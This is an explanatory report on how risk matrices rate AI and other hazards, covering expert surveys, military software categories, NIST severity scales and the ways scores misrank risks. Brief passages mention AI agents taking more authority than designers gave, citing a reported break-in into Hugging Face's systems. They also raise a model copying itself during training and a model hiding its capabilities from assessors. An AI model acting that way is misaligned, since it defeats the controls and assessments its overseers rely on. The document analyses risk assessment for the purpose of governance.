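A big advantage of giving reasons for a rating is that someone else can check them. A reviewer who doubts the rating can look at the number of users or ask to see the bias tests. After an incident, the company can find out which factors its assessors missed.

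Counting factors is still a crude way to measure likelihood. A slightly complicated data process and a badly compromised data source each add one level unless the assessor adjusts for the difference. Murphy and Matthews accept that factors may overlap and think small overlaps hardly affect the result. But under their rule of thumb, counting one problem twice can raise the likelihood from 3 to 4, which increases the score by a third. Factors based on past incidents also reintroduce the problem of having no track record, because a system that nobody has used yet has had no incidents. The question about novelty partly offsets this.

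Murphy and Matthews did not test whether the method improves ratings. They say it "requires empirical validation" in different kinds of organisation. A useful trial would have some teams rate a set of systems with the factors and others rate the same systems without them, then compare how closely the teams in each group agreed and which group's ratings better predicted later incidents.

### The MIT expert survey

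Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts for a spread of probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance.

The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. It used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

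For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030, according to its website. Experts divided 100 points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" included 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable political or social disaster such as global democratic collapse. The experts did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

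These were the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody takes additional measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
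| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic measures, every risk became less severe, but five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralisation and inequality were each at 11%. All 24 risks remained at 5% or more.

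These figures are very high, but there are good reasons not to read them as forecasts of mass death. The survey's definition of a catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Their experts specialize in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but that is as wide as the entire "Unlikely" level in the Saudi matrix.

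Readers also cannot add the figures together, because the risks overlap. An AI-designed weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one catastrophe could involve several of the risks. The survey had no question about how likely it was that at least one would happen.

### Where the experts disagreed

The intervals in the table are for the average, so they understate how much individual experts disagreed. On severity, the experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical rates, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, than about those with some precedent, such as cybercrime. Some of the disagreement was about whether the hazard exists. On AI systems that pursue their own goals, one expert thought models could soon sustain sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, while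 another argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values built into it.

The survey also has some evidence on ordinary five-point ratings, which the experts used to rate how vulnerable groups such as developers and users are to each risk. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one level of the median and most matched it exactly. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" did.

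Part of this contrast follows from the definition, because a median at the top level requires more than half the answers to be at that level, while a median in the middle can come from answers scattered on both sides. Even so, the low figure for "moderately vulnerable" is a bad sign for risk matrices, where a middle rating is the natural choice for anyone who is unsure. These experts also had the help of seeing each other's answers, which two company teams rating a system separately would not have.

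### What a spread keeps

An assessor using a risk matrix must first choose which outcome to rate. Suppose an expert divides 100 points among a hazard's possible outcomes, giving 50 to minor harm, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic. In the Australian government's grid, the assessor could fairly enter "Likely, Minor", which is rated Medium, or "Unlikely, Severe", which uses the grid's highest severity level and is rated High. Either entry would be accurate but would leave out most of what the expert believes.

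In the survey, the average probability of catastrophe with pragmatic measures ranged from 5% to 12% over five years. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 1.0% to 2.5% a year, so all 24 risks would be "Unlikely" with "Catastrophic" impact in the Saudi matrix, for a score of 8 and a level of High. They would all have the same priority, even though the experts thought some were more than twice as likely as others to end in catastrophe.

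Averaging the levels loses information too. Three risks in the table have the same average severity of 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe are 21.5%, 21.0% and 16.6%. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise, but readers who saw only the averages would not know to check. MIT's online chart, *AI Priority Risk View*, reduces each distribution to a single point, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. The chart is easier to read than 24 distributions, but it brings back some of the problems of a matrix.

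An expert's spread of points across the levels does not show how much the expert knows. An expert with no idea what will happen might put 20 points on every level, and so might one with excellent evidence that outcomes vary widely. The group average is also ambiguous, because an average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that half said 0% and half said 20%. The survey's data are public, so readers can see the individual answers behind the averages, and the written reasons help show what the points are based on.

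### Grading the authority of software

The US military has long had a similar problem with software. Engineers can test a thousand valves and count the failures, but most software is specific to one application and has no comparable history. According to the military's system-safety guidance, quoted by the software-testing vendor LDRA, software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". When engineers have no supporting analysis for software, a conservative practice is to set its probability of failure to 1 and examine how the rest of the system would respond.

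For software, the current standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, replaces likelihood with a grade for how much control the software has. Engineers combine this grade with the severity of the possible accident to get a software criticality index. The index determines the level of rigor, the minimum set of analyses and tests they must carry out, and an index of 1 requires the most work.

| Software control category | Authority of the software | Index if the accident could be catastrophic |
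|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no chance for anyone to detect a problem and intervene in time | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator may use | 3 |
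| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety-related information | 5 |

An assessor can often establish the category from the design, before the software has run and without guessing how often the AI will be wrong. An AI system that can open a dam's floodgates by itself belongs in a higher category than one that recommends opening them to an engineer, who then checks the water level on separate instruments. Developers have a sensible incentive to take authority away from the system, because doing so can reduce the required work.

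But the category describes the authority that designers gave the software, and AI agents may take more, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The software's authority can also grow without any technical change, for example if the engineer at the dam stops checking the instruments because the AI is usually right.

Misuse fits the categories even less well. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen controls no hardware, so it would rank as "Influential" at most, even though a user could kill many people with the answer. The method also relies on thorough inspection instead of estimating how often software fails, and a large language model is hard to inspect thoroughly. At an index of 1, the required work includes analysing the code, which is much less informative for such a model because its behaviour comes mainly from billions of learned numbers that engineers cannot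 read like a program.

### Rating vulnerability instead

Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed risk assessment methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Their paper, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), strongly recommends risk matrices to these companies and suggests several changes to the usual design, but warns that likelihood estimates for catastrophic scenarios may be highly speculative.

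One approach is to rate the sources of a catastrophe. A company would rate the chance that users get around each of the safeguards on its model, rather than the chance of a "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen". It is more likely to find evidence for this, from its own tests and from records of attempted misuse. But dividing a risk makes each part look smaller. In the Saudi matrix, a catastrophe with a 2% annual probability is High. Split into four separate causes of 0.5% each, it becomes four Medium risks, although the total danger has not changed. Koessler and Schuett recognise this effect and advise companies to describe all their risks at a consistent level of detail, but they give no rule for what that level should be.

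They also propose adding "global" as a severity level above "catastrophic" and giving severity more weight than likelihood when setting priorities. A global risk at the third-highest likelihood could then have top priority, while a major risk at the highest likelihood would come second. This makes a mistaken likelihood rating less damaging, provided the assessor has judged the severity correctly.

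Koessler and Schuett's most radical suggestion is to replace likelihood with vulnerability, a weakness that makes a system susceptible to harm. Assessors would rate it high, medium or low, mainly according to whether controls exist and how well they work. They could also consider whether the threat is internal or external, whether it is deliberate and how quickly the harm would develop. Koessler and Schuett recommend examining the controls with bow tie analysis, which uses a diagram with an event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and controls on the paths between them. If the event is a model copying itself during training, the controls on the left might include disconnecting the training computers from the internet, and those on the right might include software that searches for copies.

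Vulnerability is easier to investigate than likelihood because a company can inspect its own controls, and a high rating shows what needs repair. But a vulnerability rating omits the threat, so a laboratory with a weak lock gets the same rating whether nobody wants to break in or a hundred people do. The company must still judge how well its controls would work against attackers who adapt or a model that hides its capabilities, and a new hazard provides little evidence about either.

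The ratings may not separate the risks very well either. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability differently, as a group's exposure and sensitivity to a risk. Their median rating for both AI users and people affected by AI was 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. Similarly, if a company's controls against unprecedented hazards are mostly new and unproven, honest assessors may have to rate its vulnerability to most of those hazards as high.

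## Rating severity when the top level has no upper limit

A severity scale with only a few levels must put everything beyond a certain point into the top one, whether it is slightly worse or a million times worse. The severity scale in NIST's security guide has this property, and researchers at Berkeley carried it over into guidance on catastrophic AI risk. The problem remains even though severity can look easier to rate than likelihood, since an assessor can describe a disaster without knowing how probable it is.

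### Table H-3

Table H-3 of NIST Special Publication 800-30 (2012 revision) defines five levels of impact by the effect on an organisation's operations or assets, individuals, other organisations or the United States. A negligible effect is Very Low, a limited one is Low and a serious one is Moderate. A "severe or catastrophic" effect is High, and "multiple" such effects are Very High.

FIPS 199, NIST's earlier standard for grading federal information systems, uses some of the same terms (limited, serious, and severe or catastrophic) for three levels of impact, but only for harm to the organisation and to individuals. The guide added harm to other organisations and to the Nation, as well as a level at each end of the scale.

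Under NIST's scale, one severe effect of any kind is enough for a High rating. NIST counts the loss of a primary function as severe, so a software failure that stops a shop from selling anything for a month is rated High. A fatal accident gets the same rating, because NIST also counts loss of life as severe. NIST's other examples are major damage to assets and major financial loss.

None of these examples describes severe harm to a country. NIST separately lists the loss of a critical infrastructure sector and of continuity in government as possible impacts, but does not assign them to levels. An assessor can see that a national blackout counts as harm to the Nation, but must guess how high to rate it.

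The top level depends on the number of severe effects an event has, not their size. An accident that kills one worker and causes a major financial loss could be rated Very High, and so could a war. NIST does not explain whether a hundred deaths count as one severe effect or a hundred. Minor harm to individuals is rated Low no matter how many people it affects.

An open-ended top level makes some sense for an organisation that is mainly concerned with its own losses, because it cannot lose more than everything it has. A company that would go bankrupt after a €1 billion loss has little reason to distinguish that loss from one of €100 billion, but the difference matters a great deal to the people who would bear the other €99 billion.

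### Berkeley's version for AI

While NIST was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) offered text on catastrophic risks that it could use, in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They write that their scale for rating an AI system's impact "closely follows" Table H-3.

| Level | NIST's Table H-3 | Berkeley's AI scale |
|---|---|---|
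| Very High | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects | Same |
| High | A severe or catastrophic effect, such as loss of life | Same, plus a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society |
| Moderate | A serious effect, such as significant injury that is not life-threatening | Same |
| Low | A limited effect, such as minor harm to individuals | Same |
| Very Low | A negligible effect | Same |
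| Widest group considered | The Nation | The Nation or society as a whole |

Most of the added factors are ways an AI system could do harm on a very large scale. Several essential services might fail together because their software has the same weakness. The same bias might affect a large part of the population. A general-purpose model might have many dangerous uses that its developer did not intend, or speed up the development of more capable AI. Designers might also give a system the wrong goal, as when a social media algorithm designed to maximise engagement learns to recommend extremist content.

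These factors correct a weakness in the original. Suppose a lending model slightly overcharges ten million people because of where they live. Each person suffers minor harm, which is Low in Table H-3. Barrett and colleagues would have the assessor consider that the same bias affects all ten million, which could justify a High rating.

But the factors do not measure how large a disaster would be, and they are listed under High, with no new level above Very High. They also apply to a great many systems. A cutting-edge language model meets one of them just by having many possible high-impact uses, so every frontier developer would probably rate its models at least High. The factors are therefore much more useful for deciding which systems need a thorough assessment than for deciding which of two frontier models is more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues suggest turning their guidance into screening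 questions for the first purpose.

Alternatively, they allow the organisation to estimate the harm in numbers and set its own cutoffs between levels. They also tell assessors not to ignore a scenario just because they cannot yet measure its size or probability.

They argue that a company should care about harm to society because such harm could damage its reputation and sales or expose it to legal claims. This is true, but it justifies only limited concern. A developer's own losses stop at bankruptcy, so self-interest gives it no more reason to prevent a million deaths than to prevent a smaller disaster that would also bankrupt it.

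UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (September 2022), written by members of the same group, also used Table H-3 as a precedent. It urged NIST to keep a passage in its draft AI framework that recommended ceasing development when catastrophic risks are present, and pointed out that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework already led readers, through two other documents, to the table's criteria for a "catastrophic adverse effect". The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because an organisation meets those criteria if it can no longer perform one of its main functions.

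### The newer Berkeley profiles

The list of factors has since grown. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) places it under Map 5.1, the part of NIST's framework that covers likelihood and magnitude. The list still includes correlated bias, correlated failures and high-impact misuse. It also includes damage to democratic processes or trust in society, the ability to manipulate or deceive people, and loss of understanding and control of a system in real use.

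The 2025 profile connects these factors to decisions more directly. Its minimum expectations include identifying whether a model could have significant, severe or catastrophic impacts, setting limits on the risk the developer will tolerate, and checking both before each major stage of development or deployment. A developer can recognize that a model could cause a catastrophe without knowing whether it would kill a thousand people or a billion, but needs some idea of the size to set a sensible limit.

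In February 2026, the same Berkeley centre published a profile for AI agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Agents can make decisions independently and set their own sub-goals, and the profile treats them as a source of risks that methods designed for models cannot adequately address. Severity, for example, is harder to rate for agents. The worst outcome of a chatbot's answer depends largely on what a person does with it, but for an agent's task it also depends on which systems the agent can reach and what it does along the way.

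### One death and a million deaths

Some scales do put numbers on severity, but the top level can still be far too wide. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue of risks and safety methods for general-purpose AI, intended for standards writers to copy from freely. Its example risk matrix has five levels each for severity and likelihood. Severity 1 is a mild inconvenience to the user, and severity 5 is a fatality or financial damage upwards of $10 million. Likelihood 1 is a chance below 1%, and likelihood 5 is a chance above 90%. The assessor multiplies the two levels.

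Suppose two hazards each have a 0.5% chance of occurring in a year. One would kill one person and the other would kill a million. Both have likelihood 1 and severity 5, so both score 5. The expected harm is 0.005 deaths a year from the first and 5,000 from the second, a million times as much.

The score also doesn't fall when a catastrophe is made smaller but stays in the top severity level. If a developer limited the second hazard to 1,000 deaths, the limit would save an expected 4,995 lives a year, but the score would stay at 5. Reducing a trivial fault from severity 2 to severity 1 would halve that fault's score. A manager who had to show progress on a risk register would therefore do better to fix the trivial fault.

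Gipiškis and colleagues offer these levels only as an illustration, and they would be adequate for many products. A company that treats any chance of a death as its most urgent problem, and can afford to address all such risks, gains little by dividing them further. The levels become inadequate when the company has to choose between these risks, or when a low likelihood rating moves them down its list of priorities.

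### Where most of the harm comes from

The width of the top level matters most when rare events account for most of the expected harm. Here is a hypothetical technology with four kinds of accident. Gipiškis and colleagues define only the two ends of their likelihood scale, so the scores are based on the assumption that a likelihood of 2% falls in level 2 and one of 50% in level 3.

| Deaths per accident | Annual probability | Expected deaths per year | Score |
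|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 50 | 5 |

The largest accident accounts for 80% of the expected deaths but shares the lowest score, while the accident with the highest score accounts for less than 1%. All four have severity 5, so the ranking depends only on likelihood, and the deadlier accidents are less likely. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has studied further errors that the way a matrix combines its ratings can cause.

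Past records would not reveal the problem either. There is a 95% chance that fifty years would pass without either of the two largest accidents. The records would then typically show about 2.5 deaths a year, although the expected figure is 62.5.

Whether a real hazard looks like this depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the chance of an accident that kills more than x people is proportional to 1/x^α, where a smaller α means that large accidents are relatively more common. We can then divide the expected deaths into bands by the size of the accident, from 1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100, and so on up to a million.

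- If α = 2, each band contributes a tenth as much as the one before. Accidents with fewer than ten deaths account for 90% of the total.
- If α = 1, all six bands contribute equally.
- If α = 0.5, each band contributes about 3.2 times as much as the one before, and accidents with at least 100,000 deaths account for 68% of the total.

In the first case, an open-ended top level does little damage, because few of the expected deaths come from the range of outcomes it groups together. In the third case, nearly all of them do. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would predict. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats heavy tails as a feature of advanced AI risk, along with sparse data and rapid change. That is plausible for misuse of biology or loss of control,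 where one event could spread without any natural stopping point, but less plausible for a hiring tool. Too few serious AI accidents are on record to estimate α from data.

### Adding and spacing levels

The simplest remedy is to add a level, like the "global" level that Koessler and Schuett proposed above "catastrophic". This at least separates a disaster for one company from a disaster for the world. But if the new level is number 6, it scores only a fifth higher than level 5. It also has no upper limit. The top level in the MIT expert survey started at more than a million deaths, so it would also include the death of everyone on Earth, which is about 8,000 times as many.

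Extra levels also create practical problems. Adding a sixth severity level to a five-by-five matrix raises the maximum score from 25 to 30, so the organisation must redraw its cut-offs and can no longer compare new scores with old ones. Assessors must also learn to distinguish between disasters that none of them has seen.

Spacing the levels by powers of ten solves more of the problem. If level 0 is one death, level 1 is ten and level 2 is a hundred, then level 10 is ten billion, more than the world's population. Eleven levels cover every possible death toll, so the top level no longer has to be open-ended. Likelihood can follow the same pattern, with 0 for a near-certain event, −1 for one chance in ten and −2 for one in a hundred. The assessor then adds the severity and likelihood levels, as the National Bureau of Standards did in 1979 for losses measured in dollars.

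In the invented example, the million-death accident has severity 6 and a likelihood that rounds to −4. Its total of 2 represents 100 expected deaths a year, though the true figure is 50. The 10,000-death accident gets 1, and the two smallest accidents tie at 0. Despite the tie, the method ranks the most dangerous accident first instead of last.

The main drawback is that every harm needs a common unit. The example from Gipiškis and colleagues implies an exchange rate, because one death and a $10 million loss both mark the start of severity 5. Extending that rate would put a million deaths on the same level as a $10 trillion loss, a comparison some people would reject altogether. There is also no obvious way to count harms such as the collapse of a democracy. An organisation could keep separate scales for such harms, but it could not then add them up or rank them against deaths.

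The estimates may also be very poor. Experts who disagree about whether an engineered pandemic would kill a hundred thousand people or a hundred million are three levels apart, and their figures for expected harm differ by a factor of a thousand. Touzet and colleagues favour numerical estimates but warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. A manager should still know about a three-level disagreement, and a scale that ends at one death would hide it.

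### Giving severity more weight

An organisation can also make severity count for more than likelihood. In the example matrix, a near-certain mild inconvenience scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a fatal accident with a probability below 1%. Squaring the severity level before multiplying gives 5 for the inconvenience and 25 for the accident, a ranking most people would consider better.

No weighting can separate two events with the same severity level. One death and a million deaths both score 5, and the scores remain equal after squaring, cubing or any other transformation. Extra weight on severity helps only when the scale is fine enough to place such events at different levels.

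Squaring severity can also misorder risks that the original score ranked correctly. Suppose severity 2 stands for a loss of about $100,000. A fault with a 95% chance of causing that loss has an expected cost of about $95,000. A rarer fault with a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of just over $10 million has an expected cost of about $50,000. The ordinary scores, 10 and 5, rank the two faults correctly. Squaring severity changes the scores to 20 and 25, which puts the fault with the lower expected cost first. A company might accept this because it could not survive the larger loss, but it should then explain that preference, because a reader cannot easily detect it in a formula.

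### Ruling out some harms entirely

The last remedy is to stop rating certain harms and declare them unacceptable at any likelihood on the scale. NIST's advice to stop development when catastrophic risks are present is an example. With this approach, an organisation also doesn't have to put a dollar value on a million deaths.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. They recommend the same combination for AI. In one arrangement they describe, developers would model the paths from their systems to serious harm, independent experts would audit these risk models, and regulators would compare the results with risk limits set in advance.

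AI developers have great difficulty guaranteeing that a catastrophe is impossible. Engineers who design a reactor part by part can show that certain failures cannot occur under stated conditions, but developers cannot inspect a large AI model part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. Until that research succeeds, a developer who must give such a guarantee can either stop or offer something weaker.

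A margin of safety is one such weaker assurance. Gipiškis and colleagues describe how a developer could use tests of increasing difficulty to show that its current model is well short of a plausible version with dangerous capabilities. In mechanical engineering, the fasteners in a critical structure may be able to bear four or more times the expected load, and where such a margin is impractical, engineers can inspect the structure more often. "Four times" has a clear meaning there because load has a unit, but a test score does not show how far a model is from being able to cause a disaster, and a small improvement in ability might be enough to make it capable of one.

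An absolute rule also gives developers a strong incentive to understate harms near its threshold. If 1,000 deaths are unacceptable and 900 are only very bad, a developer will want to describe its worst case as 900. The rule gives no guidance on harms below the threshold, so the organisation still needs a severity scale for those. Because the rule ignores benefits, it could also block a medical system that would save far more lives than it put at risk.

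### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government publicly compares threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks in its National Risk Register. Touzet and colleagues cite the 2025 edition as an example of semi-quantitative estimation.

The register's matrix has five impact categories, from Minor to Catastrophic. Its likelihood ranges are divided at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the last. This sensibly separates rare events from very rare ones, although everything below 0.2% shares a range. Catastrophic has no upper limit, so a pandemic that killed a large part of the population would get the same impact rating as a disaster that barely qualified.

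The matrix has no separate entry for AI. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that it assesses separately from sudden emergencies, although a cyberattack that used AI could still count as a cyberattack. Officials therefore do not have to sum up everything AI might do in a single cell, but readers cannot use the matrix to compare AI with a pandemic.

In 2021, a House of Lords committee on extreme risks criticised the assessment behind the register for looking only two years ahead and for paying too little attention to unlikely events with very severe consequences. The government has since lengthened the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two years for malicious threats. An event with a 0.1% annual chance has about a 0.2% chance within two years and a 0.5% chance within five, so the longer period makes rare disasters easier to notice,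 but it does not help officials distinguish a catastrophic impact from one a thousand times worse.

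## Combining two ratings in a matrix

An organisation can rate likelihood and severity carefully and still rank its risks in the wrong order, because the rule for combining the ratings can add errors. Most organisations multiply the two ratings, and the product depends on the arbitrary numbers they assigned to the levels.

### Why the product has no fixed order

Suppose hazard A has likelihood 2 and severity 5, and hazard B has likelihood 4 and severity 3. Multiplying the two ratings ranks B first, with 12 against 10. If the five severity levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, A ranks first, with 32 against 16.

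| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity, numbered 1–5 | Score | Severity, numbered 1–16 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

Both numberings put the severity levels in the same order, and order is the only information an ordinal scale contains. Neither hazard has changed and no assessor has revised a rating, but A's score is now twice B's. An organisation could reasonably have started with either numbering.

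Adding the ratings doesn't solve the problem. A and B tie at 7 under the first numbering, but A scores 18 and B scores 8 under the second. The tie at 7 also disappears when the ratings are multiplied instead. This contradicts Talbot (2017), who writes in a defence of risk matrices that adding and multiplying give the same functional results when people set priorities.

The US Army's matrix scores each cell with a weighted sum, in which consequence has a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4. Wall describes the scores as products, but in a product these weights would not affect the ranking, because they would multiply every cell by the same 0.24. Wall found no guidance on how the two ratings should be combined.

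Some pairs of hazards are safe from all this. A five-by-five matrix has 25 cells and therefore 300 pairs of different cells, which divide into three equal groups:

- In 100 pairs, one cell is higher on both scales. It gets the higher product under any positive numbers that keep the levels in order, and it really is the greater risk if the ratings are right.
- In 100 pairs, the cells share a level on one scale. The score always favours the same cell, but the true order may be different. For example, two hazards rated "Unlikely" in the Saudi matrix could have annual probabilities of 1% and 9%.
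- In 100 pairs, one cell is higher in likelihood and the other in severity, as with A and B. Either can come first, depending on the numbers.

People most need help with the comparisons in the last group, because when one risk is both more likely and more severe than another, they can rank the two without a matrix.

Krisper identifies a related problem when the two scales have different spacing. Suppose each likelihood level covers 20 percentage points, while each severity level is ten times worse than the one below. A hazard at level 4 on both scales scores 16, and raising either rating to level 5 brings the score to 20. But raising the likelihood might mean going from 70% to 90%, which increases expected harm by less than a third, while raising the severity increases it tenfold.

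### Design choices that change the ranking

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2013) reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that presented matrices as best practice. It also took one published example, a drilling operation that could lose fluid in part of a well, and changed features of the matrix that its designers had chosen freely.

In 25 of the 30 papers, a higher number meant a greater risk. In the other five, 1 was the most likely or most severe level, so the smallest product marked the worst risk. The direction should make no difference, since changing it only reverses the labels.

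| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score, high is worst | Score, low is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (2nd) | $1.2 million (3rd) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3rd) | $1.25 million (2nd) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1st) | $2.5 million (1st) |

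The blowout goes from last to first when the scales change direction. The last column, which multiplies each probability by its loss, ranks the risks in the opposite order to the ordinary scores. The two smaller expected losses are nearly equal, so their order means little, but the blowout's is twice as large as either. That figure assumes that a blowout costs between $20 million and $80 million. Thomas and colleagues put the loss from BP's Macondo disaster at around $50 billion. A loss of that size would raise the blowout's expected loss to $2.5 billion but leave its score at 12.

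They then changed the boundaries between the likelihood levels. The lowest level ended at 1%, and each later boundary was a fixed multiple of the one before. When the multiple is 2.15, for example, the boundaries are 1%, 2.15%, 4.6%, 9.9% and 21.4%. Working out the ordinary scores for three very similar multiples gives three different rankings:

| Multiple | Fluid loss | Well control | Blowout | Ranked first |
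|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 6 = 24 | Well control |
| 2.20 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | Fluid loss and blowout |
| 2.25 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 6 = 18 | Fluid loss |

The probabilities are 40%, 10% and 5% throughout. An engineer would have no basis for choosing a multiple of 2.20 over 2.25, but the choice determines whether a blowout ties for first place or ranks last. The ranking did not change in one of the four tests that Thomas and colleagues ran, in which they moved the boundaries between severity levels on a scale where high numbers meant high risk.

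They also measured how much the scores distort the size of a difference, using a "lie factor" adapted from work on misleading graphs. This is the proportional change in the real quantity divided by the proportional change in the score, so an undistorted scale would have a factor of 1. In the drilling matrix, the midpoint loss rises by 380% from severity level 3 ($625,000) to level 4 ($3 million), while the score rises by 33%, giving a lie factor of 11.4. In one of the reviewed papers, the average lie factor was 96 for consequences and 5,935 for probabilities.

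A company can avoid arguing about these choices by fixing one matrix for everyone. Its teams will then be more consistent, though they will all make the same errors. Companies that fix different matrices will still disagree, as those in the oil industry did. One paper used "frequent" for events that happen more than once a year, and another used it for events that happen more than once in ten years.

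### Matrices that use only colours

A designer can avoid arithmetic altogether by assigning a colour directly to each cell, as the Australian government does with its levels of Low, Medium and High. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined whether such colours can agree with an underlying quantity, likelihood multiplied by severity, when both run from 0 to 1. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three requirements:

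- **Weak consistency.** Every hazard in a red cell is a greater risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** A hazard that grows gradually in both likelihood and severity cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks get the same colour. No grid can achieve this fully, so Cox requires it only for red and green and lets the colours between them overlap.

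These conditions rule out most designs. Weak consistency alone means that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose a red cell covers likelihoods from 0.6 to 0.8, the green cell below it covers 0.4 to 0.6, and both cover severities from 0.6 to 0.8. A hazard in the green cell with likelihood 0.59 and severity 0.79 has a risk of 0.47, while a hazard in the red cell with likelihood and severity both 0.61 has a risk of only 0.37. At any shared edge, some green hazards have a higher risk than some red ones, because lines of equal risk slope downwards while cell edges are horizontal or vertical.

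Red cells cannot appear in the bottom row or left column. Those cells extend to zero likelihood or zero severity, so each contains some hazards that pose almost no risk, less than some hazards in the green corner.

Together, the three requirements leave only one way to colour a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours. According to Krisper, a five-by-five matrix with equally spaced levels has two. This is the four-by-four version:

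| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Even this matrix misranks some risks. A hazard with likelihood 0.24 and severity 0.99 is green, although its risk of 0.24 is higher than the 0.07 of a yellow hazard with 0.26 for both. Cox's rules prevent such reversals between red and green, but not between yellow and its neighbours. The consultancy Primatech nevertheless advises that designers can avoid reversals by mapping levels to risk ranks carefully. Thomas and colleagues found that all 30 papers they reviewed broke at least one of Cox's rules and treated yellow as a real category of medium risk.

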